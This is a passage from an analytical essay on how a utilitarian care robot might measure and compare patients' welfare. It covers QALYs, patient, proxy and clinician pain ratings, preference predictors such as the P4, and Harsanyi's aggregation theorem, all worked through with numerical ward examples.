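The QALY works better in NICE's appraisals. Of the 39 decisions that Biz and colleagues studied, 37 used models that followed patients for between ten years and a lifetime. These models average over a large group, so differences in how much patients mind pain partly cancel out. A robot with one resident can't average over other people, so its estimate will be wrong every night if she minds pain far more than most people do.

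*Refined utilitarianism in practice* (Küçükuncular, 2026) defends the NHS as a utilitarian institution but argues that it maximises welfare through rules and institutions, "not through crude calculus at the bedside". A robot that scored each errand in QALYs would be doing that kind of bedside calculation.

The scale barely measures several things that a care robot affects. No heading in the EQ-5D covers dignity, so a man washed by a robot with the door open gets the same score as a man washed in private, unless the exposure makes him anxious. Company can count under "usual activities", which include family and leisure, but a resident who has been lonely for years may report no problem there because none of her usual activities involve other people. Pirni and colleagues ask whether a utilitarian care robot should count only years of life or also economic, psychological and social wellbeing.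 QALYs include more than years of life but much less than that full list.

The questionnaire would record staff strain, such as a nurse's sore back, if staff filled it in, but appraisals seldom include carers of any kind. NICE cites a review of its guidance up to 2022 that found only 4 per cent of technology appraisals had counted the quality of life of patients' carers. OHE adds that carers often report mild to moderate problems, which fall in the part of the scale that the new value set compresses most. A robot that saved every nurse on the ward a little pain might therefore gain few QALYs even if the hospital counted all the nurses.

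### What people choose and what they feel

The scores from a time trade-off are decision utilities, which reflect what people choose or say they would give up. Experienced utility is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment, added up over time. Bentham's calculus and the 2007 version of JEREMY's formula are both about experienced utility. In principle, measuring experienced utility solves the problem of the twenty minutes, because you could ask the resident how frightened she is each minute and add up her answers.

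The two can favour different actions. Suppose a robot can lift a woman out of bed quickly or slowly, and she rates her pain each minute from 0 to 10.

| | Pain in each minute | Total pain | Worst minute | Last minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick lift | 3, 8 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow lift | 3, 8, 4, 2 | 17 | 8 | 2 |

The quick lift causes less pain, but she may remember the slow one as better and ask for it the next day. Memories of pain often depend more on its worst and last moments than on its length, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the peak-end rule. A robot that maximised experienced utility would therefore lift her quickly against her wishes. Following her choices instead would give her six more points of pain every morning.

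The total is incomplete, though, because memories cause feelings too. If the quick lift makes her dread the next one for an hour, that dread is part of her experience and could easily outweigh the six points, but a robot that measured only the minutes in the hoist would miss it.

Decision utility fits desire theories of welfare, and experienced utility fits hedonism, so switching from one to the other also changes the account of welfare. Decision utility can cover things a person values apart from how they feel, like the clear head that Ms A might want for her daughter's visit. But members of the public who have never had severe hip pain have to guess what ten years of it would be like, and may guess badly.

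### Whose rating should count

People who live with an illness or disability often rate their own condition higher than the public does. One explanation is adaptation. Someone who can no longer walk learns new skills, finds other things to enjoy and stops comparing each day with her old life. People who imagine losing the use of their legs tend to think about the loss and forget the parts of daily life that wouldn't change. Part of the gap may also come from how people use scales, if a patient who says "good" means "good for someone with my illness".

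Using patients' own ratings can raise or lower their priority for treatment, depending on what the treatment does. Suppose full health scores 1, and the public gives a year in a wheelchair 0.5 while a woman who uses one gives it 0.8. If a treatment saves her life but she still needs the wheelchair, each extra year is worth 0.8 by her rating and 0.5 by the public's, so using her rating raises her priority. If a treatment restores her ability to walk, it gains only 0.2 a year by her rating, compared with 0.5 by the public's, which lowers it.

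NICE requires health states to be valued using the preferences of a representative sample of the UK population. Supporters of this approach argue that the public pays for the health service and that anyone may need it one day. They also worry that adaptation can hide a real loss. A resident who has given up hope of going outdoors may report that she is content, and a robot that relied on her rating would assign little benefit to taking her out. Supporters of patients' ratings reply that patients know what the condition is like, and that it is insulting to tell a disabled woman who enjoys her life that strangers have rated it half as valuable as their own. Küçükuncular notes a related dispute over whether QALYs unfairly disadvantage disabled and older people.

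The argument about who pays applies more to a national budget than to a robot at someone's bedside. When the robot decides how to lift one woman, it spends no one else's money, and the average opinion of 1,200 people is a poor substitute for hers. The robot should use that average only when she can't say what she wants, if at all.

The choice of rating matters more when scores can fall below 0. Suppose the public's score for a resident's state is −0.2 and he is likely to live another two years. If he stops breathing, saving him lowers the total by 0.4 QALYs, so a robot that maximised QALYs would let him die without calling anyone, even if he was glad to be alive. A committee can use negative scores to compare treatments without concluding that a particular man is better off dead, but a robot that takes the action with the highest total would act as if he were. A designer could require the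 robot to call for help whatever the total, but it would then no longer always maximise QALYs.

Public ratings also don't show how the public wants to share care between people. OHE points out that participants in a time trade-off consider their own health. When researchers instead ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many participants put better quality of life before longer life, whereas the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life. Both results can reflect sincere views because the questions differ.

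### Cost as a stand-in for need

All these scales require someone to ask people questions, so designers may prefer a number that the hospital already has. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American algorithm whose makers had done this. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It ranked them by how much their care was likely to cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more to treat.

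The researchers found that Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Its predictions of cost were accurate for both groups, so testing them would not have revealed the problem.

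In a hypothetical example, two women have the same heart disease and diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't take time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,000. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it takes the first woman and rejects the second, who probably needs the help more.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained versions of the algorithm to predict other things, including the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up a markedly larger share of the highest-scoring group when the algorithm predicted flare-ups, even though it used the same kind of records. The bias had come mainly from the choice of what to predict, so better predictions of cost would not have removed it.

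A care robot could repeat the mistake without using money. Suppose it estimates each resident's need for help by counting how often she presses her call button. A woman who can't reach the button, or who doesn't like to bother the staff, would get a score of zero. The robot would visit her less, and if it learned from its own records, it would treat its few visits as further evidence that she needed little.

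## Estimating the welfare of a particular patient

A scale defines what each score means, but the robot still has to decide which score to give Ms A tonight. It could ask her, ask someone who knows her, read her face and pulse, or predict her wishes from what she and other people have said before.

### What one wrong score does

In the ward example, Ms A's relief scored 2, so calling the nurse came to 0.3 and staying with Mr B came to 0.2. Suppose the robot judges from her quiet voice that the relief would be worth only 1. Calling then comes to 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the robot stays with Mr B and leaves Ms A in pain. A robot that underestimates her pain will probably also underestimate how much she minds waiting. If it scores the wait 0 instead of −1, staying rises to 1.0, which is 1.5 higher than calling.

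Missing data, random error and shared bias can all produce a wrong score, and each needs a different remedy. Data are missing when the robot has no score for Ms A, perhaps because she cannot speak. The program still has to enter numbers in her row. If it enters 0 for both her relief and her wait, it treats her as if she felt nothing, and the totals become −1.3 for calling and 1.0 for staying.

Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low. Averaging several independent estimates reduces it. If one estimate is typically off by 2 points, the average of four is typically off by 1.

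Shared bias pushes the estimates for a group of people in the same direction. Averaging does not reduce it, and a hundred raters who share the bias will agree, which makes the wrong answer look reliable.

### Asking the patient

The obvious way to find out how much Ms A hurts is to ask her. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova et al., 2024) calls self-reported quality of life the gold standard. A hedonist would agree that nobody else has access to Ms A's pain as direct as her own.

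Patients sometimes report less pain than they feel. *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* gives some of their reasons. One participant claimed a high pain tolerance and so usually gave a low number. Another gave low numbers because the pain had usually eased by the day of the appointment. A third thought the doctor knew better than the patient how much it hurt. These accounts don't show how common under-reporting is.

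Delirium, a sudden confusion that often accompanies serious illness, is one of several conditions that can temporarily leave a patient unable to decide about treatment. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make a key treatment decision when doctors need one. But a man who cannot weigh the risks of an operation may still be able to say that his hip hurts. Because delirium comes and goes, a robot can also ask him again an hour later.

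People with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life reliably, according to evidence cited by Engel and colleagues. As dementia progresses, failing memory, attention and insight make their answers harder to trust. Short, simple questions can help. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) used four such questions about daily mood and satisfaction in a survey of 382 people with dementia, whose average age was almost 86. A robot could read these questions aloud every morning.

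Young children often cannot answer questions about their pain. In *Assessment and Treatment of Pain in Hospitalized Children*, over 80 per cent of the people interviewed were carers, because many of the children were too young or too sick. The interviewers approached only families of children whose charts recorded some pain, about a quarter of admissions, so they probably missed children whose pain nobody had written down. A robot that reads the same charts would score unrecorded pain as no pain. The interviews may also have missed painful procedures done while the parents were away, such as early-morning blood tests.

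### Relatives and care staff

When patients cannot report their own welfare, a proxy usually reports it for them. Engel and colleagues combined 96 studies in which people with dementia rated their own quality of life and proxies rated it using the same questionnaire. Most of the proxies were relatives, and proxies gave lower ratings on nearly every questionnaire. One exception was the DEMQOL, a dementia questionnaire on which proxies gave slightly higher ratings. On the older version of the EQ-5D, in studies that asked proxies for their own opinion, people with dementia averaged 0.72 and their proxies 0.55. A robot that used the proxies' average would value an extra year of such a person's life at 0.17 QALYs less than one that used the self-ratings.

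The gap between proxies' and patients' ratings grows as dementia gets worse. When proxies gave their own opinion, Engel and colleagues found a gap of 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate dementia and 1.28 in severe dementia, though the last figure comes from only four comparisons. A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary between people. The robot therefore relies on proxies most in severe dementia, where their ratings differ most from the patient's own. Patients' self-reports also become less dependable at that stage, so proxy error may not explain the whole gap.

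Some of the gap between patients' and carers' ratings comes from the wording of the question. A questionnaire can ask a daughter how she thinks her mother is, or how her mother would answer. One study in the review asked carers both. People with Alzheimer's disease gave themselves an average of 34.7 points. Their carers gave them 29.5 when giving their own view and 32.1 when answering as the patient would, so the second question halved the gap.

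People with dementia also tend to compare themselves with others of their age, while relatives compare them with the person they used to be. A daughter who rates her mother's welfare as low because her mother no longer reads may be right on an objective list theory, even if her mother enjoys her days. Whether the robot's designer should treat the daughter's lower score as biased therefore depends on the designer's account of welfare.

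Correcting the average would not make the individual ratings reliable. Suppose Mrs D rates her own quality of life at 30 and Mr E rates his at 40, while their daughters rate them at 36 and 26 respectively. The daughters' average is 4 points too low. Adding 4 to each daughter's rating gives 40 and 30. The average is now right, but the robot would go to Mr E even though Mrs D is worse off.

Real ratings have a similar problem. Engel and colleagues found an overall agreement of 0.3 between patients' and proxies' ratings in the six studies that reported a standard measure, on which 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 is poor. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease* covered 1,330 people with dementia, who rated their own quality of life at 33.2 points on average, while their proxies rated it at 29.8. Agreement was poor both at home, with informal carers as proxies, and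 in institutions, with professionals.

It is unclear whether staff make better proxies than relatives. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* pooled four studies with 1,290 people and found no significant difference between the average ratings of staff and relatives. Sakka and colleagues found that homecare nurses' ratings followed patients' own answers more closely than relatives' ratings did. *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,056 pairs of staff and relative ratings from 86 English care homes. The median staff score was slightly higher, at 104 compared with 101 for relatives, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.35.

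Robertson and colleagues also found that staff gave higher ratings in homes with fewer staff per resident. Perhaps the residents there were better off, but overstretched staff may also notice less. If so, a care company that used staff ratings to distribute its robots would send the fewest to the most understaffed homes.

### How clinicians rate pain

Nurses and doctors, who judge pain every day, usually rate it lower than their patients do. *Delivery of Multimodal Analgesia to Effectively Treat Acute Pain* summarises a systematic review of 80 studies, with 20,496 participants, that compared clinicians' ratings with patients' own. Clinicians underestimated pain in 78 per cent of the studies, matched the patients in 21 per cent and overestimated it in 1 per cent. They underestimated it in 91 per cent of the studies that had over 200 patients and a randomised or blinded design. The underestimates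 were also larger when the pain was more severe, which is when a mistake harms welfare most.

These are percentages of studies, so they don't show how likely a clinician is to underestimate a particular patient. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* reports how often this happened among 77 emergency patients. Doctors rated the pain too low in 70 per cent of cases, too high in 17 per cent and correctly in 13 per cent. Almost half the patients called their pain severe, but the doctors rated only about a quarter as having severe pain.

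In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, 36 nurses and 100 patients rated the same pain. In triage, where staff decide who needs treatment first, the nurses' average was 7.6 and the patients' was 9.1. In the treatment area, the averages were 5.9 and 7.4. A robot could correct most of this underestimation by adding 1.5 to every nurse's rating. It would still have trouble estimating an individual patient's pain, because the correlation between the nurses' and patients' ratings was 0.61 in triage and only 0.37 in the treatment area.

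A single correction would also fail if clinicians underestimate some groups' pain more than others'. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* cites evidence that underestimation starts during medical training, increases with experience, and mainly affects women and ethnic minorities. A popular theory is that clinicians who have seen extreme suffering raise their standard for what counts as severe. If nurses rate women's pain 2 points too low and men's 1 point too low, adding 1.5 to every rating leaves the women's ratings half a point too low and the men's half a point too high. The robot needs a separate correction for each group, which it can calculate only from self-reports by people in that group.

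A bias that lowered every patient's pain score equally would leave their ranking unchanged, but it could still harm them because the robot also weighs their pain against the nurse's interruption, whose score isn't lowered. The person who enters the scores may also have a stake in the result. Misselhorn notes in *Machine Ethics in Care* that JEREMY's users may underestimate the harm to others when they expect to benefit themselves. A tired nurse who fills in Ms A's row could underrate her pain both from bias and from self-interest.

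### Reading faces and vital signs

Sensors are an attractive alternative because self-interest doesn't bias their readings. Misselhorn explains that if Utilibot's readings of vital signs suggested a heart attack, the robot could also look for outward symptoms and ask the user about chest pain or nausea.

The questions are necessary because the robot can't identify a feeling from vital signs. Pain, fear and a walk to the bathroom can all raise someone's pulse. A pulse of 110 beats a minute is a reason for the robot to check on Ms A, but the robot can't tell from it whether to score her relief as 1 or 2.

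Automated recognition of pain or emotion also uses facial expressions, voices and movements. Developers collect recordings, attach a score to each one, and train a program to predict the scores of new recordings. The program's errors depend heavily on where the scores came from. If patients supplied them, the recordings show only people who could report their pain, so the developers have to assume that patients who can no longer speak express pain in the same way. If clinicians supplied them, the program may learn to rate women's pain too low, as clinicians do. Testing the program against more ratings from the same clinicians would not expose this bias, because those ratings would also be too low.

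Illness can also weaken the link between a feeling and its expression, as it does in many people with Parkinson's disease. A program trained on other people's faces could misread them, as carers do. Suppose it is right about 90 per cent of the patients without Parkinson's but only 40 per cent of those with it, who make up a tenth of the ward. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 per cent, even though it is wrong about most of the patients with Parkinson's. A hospital should therefore ask for separate error rates for each kind of patient it treats, and ask whether the program tends to overestimate or underestimate their welfare.

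Emotion is probably harder to recognise than physical difficulty. Engel and colleagues cite evidence that proxies agree with patients more about things they can observe, such as mobility, than about emotional wellbeing, and a camera also relies on outward signs. The camera's main advantage is that it can watch all night, so it might catch a grimace during an early-morning blood test that no parent saw. The robot could then ask the child or fetch someone, without relying on the program's score.

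### Predicting what a patient would choose

On a desire theory of welfare, the robot also needs information about what a patient wants. This could come from an advance directive, a document in which people record their treatment wishes in case they later cannot express them. But most people never write one, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Hospital records can also be misleading. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their records only 30.2 per cent of the time.

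Doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined illnesses, and the surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

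The review doesn't support the claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, since a coin toss would be right only half the time on a yes-or-no question. But surrogates with poor judgement can still score a high percentage when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs whether the patient would accept a drug that dissolves clots.

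| | Patient accepted | Patient refused |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted acceptance | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted refusal | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates correctly predicted the choices of 192 patients, or 96 per cent. Since 195 patients accepted, a stranger who predicted acceptance every time would have been right about 97.5 per cent of them. The surrogates predicted only one of the five refusals.

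A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement with the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, 97.5 per cent of patients accepted and surrogates predicted acceptance equally often, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Observed agreement was 0.96, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Over four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time, but kappa was never above 0.18.

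Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment and found that surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Both extremes came from one experiment with only 14 pairs. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Some surrogates may therefore make mistakes because they misunderstand the illness, and if larger studies confirm this, a robot could show them the video. The evidence on whether conversations help is more mixed than the 2006 review suggests. In a study of 300 pairs, surrogates were more accurate if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail, but a study of 2,750 pairs found that no kind of planning reduced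 their errors.

People also overestimate how well they know their partners. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over to predict their partners' wishes for the end of life. Depending on the question, 35 to 81 per cent answered correctly, although more than 80 per cent felt they knew these wishes rather well or very well. Confident respondents were more accurate, so a robot can learn something by asking a surrogate how sure he is, but it shouldn't assume that a confident surrogate is right.

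Some of surrogates' errors are systematic. Meier and colleagues cite evidence that surrogates project their own preferences onto patients and tend to choose more aggressive treatment than patients want. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some mistakes arise because surrogates and patients have different attitudes to risk. For example, a husband may know that his wife values independence and still take a risk on her behalf that she would refuse.

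Even an accurate prediction of a patient's wishes may go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes in unexpected ways. What a patient said five years ago is evidence of what she wanted then, so a robot should still ask her now if she can answer.

### Predicting from other people's answers

A computer could base its guess on what similar people want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a very simple rule of this kind. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that the patient would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient. It was right in 78.5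 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. The surrogates did better than the 68 per cent in the earlier review, probably because these scenarios were easier.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models that use personal information to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The models used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

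The best model probably improves only modestly on a simple guess. Meier and colleagues used a smaller sample from the Swiss part of the same survey, and 63.3 per cent of that sample wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar in the full sample, a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, around 7 percentage points below the best model.

The robot also needs to know how much the patient would gain or lose, which a preference predictor does not estimate. Suppose the predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that a patient wants resuscitation. If being resuscitated is worth 100 points to him if he wants it and −300 if he doesn't, its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so the robot should not call the resuscitation team. If unwanted resuscitation is worth −100 instead, the expected utility is +40 and the robot should call.

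A predictor can also be wrong about a whole group. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. It also reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A model could miss these differences if it ignored ethnicity, but including ethnicity might lead it to treat mistrust of hospitals as a lasting preference for more treatment.

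Language models may contain some information about people's preferences from their training on human writing. Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) quotes a working paper in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans were given pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is useful for estimating what people generally value, but the model had no information about the individual and would give the same answer for everyone.

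### Models trained on one person's words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues propose training a language model, which they call a P4, on a patient's own emails, messages, records and other writing. They argue that it should be more accurate than group statistics, especially for people with unusual wishes. A statistical predictor will usually be wrong about a Swiss pensioner who rejects a treatment that most Swiss pensioners want, but a P4 trained on her letters might predict her refusal.

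Tests of language models on related tasks have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 artificial patients generated from real cancer patients' answers. Each question offered two treatments that differed in things like expected survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 per cent accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy was 53 per cent with 5 examples, barely better than guessing, and 64 per cent with 10.

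*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found almost no such learning when language models were given 20 of a person's kidney allocation decisions to predict their other choices from. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82 per cent accuracy when people had to pick a patient, and 76 per cent when they could also remain undecided. The decisions therefore contained enough information to predict the person's choices, but the language models failed to use it.

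Developers and supporters of the P4 report more favourable figures. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but not how many people took part. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a study in which a language model with access to long interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this model had the whole interview in its input when it answered. A P4 would instead have to learn from years of writing during training, which she expects to be less accurate. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design.

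### Objections from autonomy

Apart from the dispute over accuracy, critics of statistical preference predictors argue that they fail to respect a patient's autonomy even when they are right, because they infer his wishes from those of similar people and ignore his own values. Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 partly to meet this objection.

An act utilitarian has less reason to accept the objection. If two predictions of a man's wishes are equally accurate, acting on either one does him the same good, whatever evidence it is based on. But the utilitarian has to count any distress that the method causes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported using predictors. A major theme was that surrogates should decide how to make the treatment decision. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to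 deny expensive care, or that the programs might be biased against minority groups. A robot that overruled the family because its program was slightly more accurate could cause enough fear and anger to outweigh the benefit.

Another objection is that a program cannot understand the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues attribute it to Starke and Jox, who think that respecting the patient requires applying those reasons, and that one must know the person to do so. Earp and colleagues reply that a program may understand reasons in some senses but not in others, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. Their reply matters less for a utilitarian robot, which needs a program that predicts correctly, whether or not it understands the reasons.

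It is hard to check whether a program predicts correctly. Once a patient has lost capacity, nobody can ask him what he would have chosen before, and even if he recovers, the illness may have changed his mind. Earp and colleagues point out that this problem affects relatives' predictions just as much. They propose comparing relatives and programs by testing both on people who can still answer, including some close to losing capacity. These tests can show which predictor does better in imagined illnesses, but not whether it will do as well in real ones, since, as *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes, preferences can change radically in response to illness.

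Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If a woman's writing includes what she wanted, her family and doctors can read it for themselves and don't need a P4. If it doesn't, the P4 will rely on patterns it learned from other people but still answer in her style, so her family may believe the answer is hers. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned a link between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. Its prediction might happen to be right, but it wouldn't be based on the woman's values.

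The dilemma is weaker when the evidence is partial. A patient may never have mentioned resuscitation but have written hundreds of messages about independence, pain and her grandchildren. Together these might indicate whether she would want it, even if no single message does. The kidney experiment supports this, since a simple model found a usable pattern in 20 decisions that did not include the one it had to predict.

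As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a program that searches a patient's writing and shows the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and contexts. If a woman once wrote "never let them put tubes in me", her family could see whether she sent it to her sister last month or wrote it ten years ago as a joke about a television drama. A P4 trained on the message would lose these details. The search program works well when relatives and doctors have time to read and discuss the results, but a robot alone with her at night would have to decide without their help whether she had been joking.

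## Adding one person's welfare to another's

Even if the robot's estimates were perfect, it couldn't add Ms A's score to Mr B's. It would know how Ms A's pain tonight compares with every other pain she has had, and how much Mr B would mind a fall compared with everything else that could happen to him. But each score would be correct only on that person's own scale. Similarly, when a bath warms up, a Celsius thermometer may show a rise of 5 degrees and a Fahrenheit one a rise of 9. Both are accurate, but the two rises need converting to the same scale before they can be added.

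JEREMY treats "very displeasurable" as meaning the same thing for everyone, so it doesn't convert one person's ratings to another's scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a similar problem with voters who grade the options: if some grade more harshly than others, one voter's A may reflect no higher an opinion than another's B. Ms A may similarly apply a stricter standard than other people if she reserves "very" for childbirth.

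What the robot lacks is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more welfare than another. Let w be the worth of one of Ms A's points, counted in points of Mr B and the nurse, whose scales happen to match. The ward totals become:

calling the nurse = 1.6w − 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.6w − 1.3

staying with Mr B = 1.0 − 0.8w

The totals are equal when 2.4w = 2.3, so w is about 0.96. Under JEREMY's assumption that w is 1, the robot calls the nurse. If Ms A's points are worth 5 per cent less than the others', it stays, even though everyone has reported their feelings accurately.

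The robot doesn't need to know where each person's scale starts. The economist Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that a utilitarian has to compare differences in utility between people, but not levels. For example, adding 10 to both of Ms A's entries would raise both totals by 10w and not change the choice.

A different formula would not remove the need for w. Kenneth Arrow looked for a method of ranking three or more options that gives a complete and consistent ranking for any set of individual preferences. The method must rank one option above another if everyone prefers the first, compare two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not simply follow one person. Arrow proved that no method can meet all these requirements using individual rankings alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Amartya Sen showed that this remains impossible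 even if each person's scores also measure how strong their preferences are, so long as nobody can compare the scores between people. If everyone's scores share a common unit, it becomes possible, and the utilitarian sum is one method that works.

### Can anyone know the exchange rate?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody could establish scientifically how one person's welfare compares with another's. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, summarises Robbins's view as being that such comparisons are "purely normative", though Robbins accepted that normative analysis had an important role in economics. In a comment reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), Robbins called the practical implications of his disagreement with another economist "very slender".

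If Robbins was right, a robot's designer can still set w to 1, but has to defend that choice as a value judgement, because no sensor or survey could show that it is correct.

Harsanyi thought these doubts were exaggerated. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can usually make a reasonable guess about which friend would enjoy it most. He proposed that people get different utility from the same circumstances because of their genes, education and experience. If the psychological laws behind these differences were known, a single function could give anyone's utility from their circumstances and characteristics. Nobody knows this function, so people have to estimate it. They will often be wrong about someone from a very different background, but that doesn't make their judgements meaningless. Harsanyi expected the most trouble with things like esoteric art, where an outsider can't tell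 great enjoyment from self-deception. He expected much less with the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, and a care robot deals mostly with those calamities.

Pivato adds that people already compare different minds when they think about their own lives. A woman may judge that she enjoys playing the piano more now than as a teenager, although her personality has changed a great deal. However, she remembers being that teenager, while Ms A has no memories of being Mr B.

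Harsanyi's argument also has a gap. Suppose psychologists found laws that predicted everything Ms A says and does. She would behave the same way whether one of her points was worth one of Mr B's or two, so they could not work out w from these laws without assuming that people who are alike in body and behaviour feel alike. The assumption is reasonable, and doctors rely on it daily, but correctly predicting behaviour would not test it.

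### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

Even if people's welfare is comparable, a utilitarian needs a reason to add it up instead of, say, looking only at the worst-off person. Bentham told his readers to sum but, according to Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, never tried to justify it. Harsanyi had conceded in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1955, that the naive version of the sum had not survived its critics. His aggregation theorem was meant to put it on firmer ground. The theorem is about prospects, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it has three premises:

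1. For each person, the ranking of prospects from worse to better for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the ranking is complete and consistent, and mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not reverse their order.
2. The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, obeys the same axioms.
3. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

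Given these premises, each person's utilities can be scaled so that the better prospect overall is always the one with the greater sum of expected utilities.

This is because, if the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to call the nurse or stay, each person's expected utility is halfway between that person's utilities for the two actions. By premise 2, the overall score of the toss must be halfway between the scores of the two actions. By premise 3, the overall score depends only on the individual expected utilities. So whenever everyone's utility is halfway between two values, the overall score is halfway too, and the same reasoning works for any other odds. Only a weighted sum has this property, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

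Greaves notes that critics have questioned premises 2 and 3. Suppose two residents have an equal claim to the robot's last visit of the evening, and visiting either would be equally good overall. Premise 2 implies that tossing a coin is no better than just picking one of them, though many people think the coin is fairer. Utilitarians can reply that total welfare should include the resentment of the resident who was passed over, but this reply works only if she finds out.

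Premise 3 can conflict with equality. Suppose one plan gives each of two residents 4.9 units of welfare for certain, while under another a coin toss decides which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each resident's expected welfare is 5 under the coin plan, so premise 3 favours it, even though it is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

The three premises don't determine the weight w. Expected utility theory doesn't fix the unit of each person's scale, so a sum in which Ms A's points count half and a sum in which they count double both satisfy the premises. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism, in which one person's welfare may count for more than another's.

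Harsanyi's other argument imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone affected. With a one-in-three chance of being each of Ms A, Mr B and the nurse, the observer would want the action with the highest average utility, which is also the action with the highest total. But the observer first has to decide how bad it is to be Ms A in pain compared with being Mr B on the floor, which is the same comparison that w represents.

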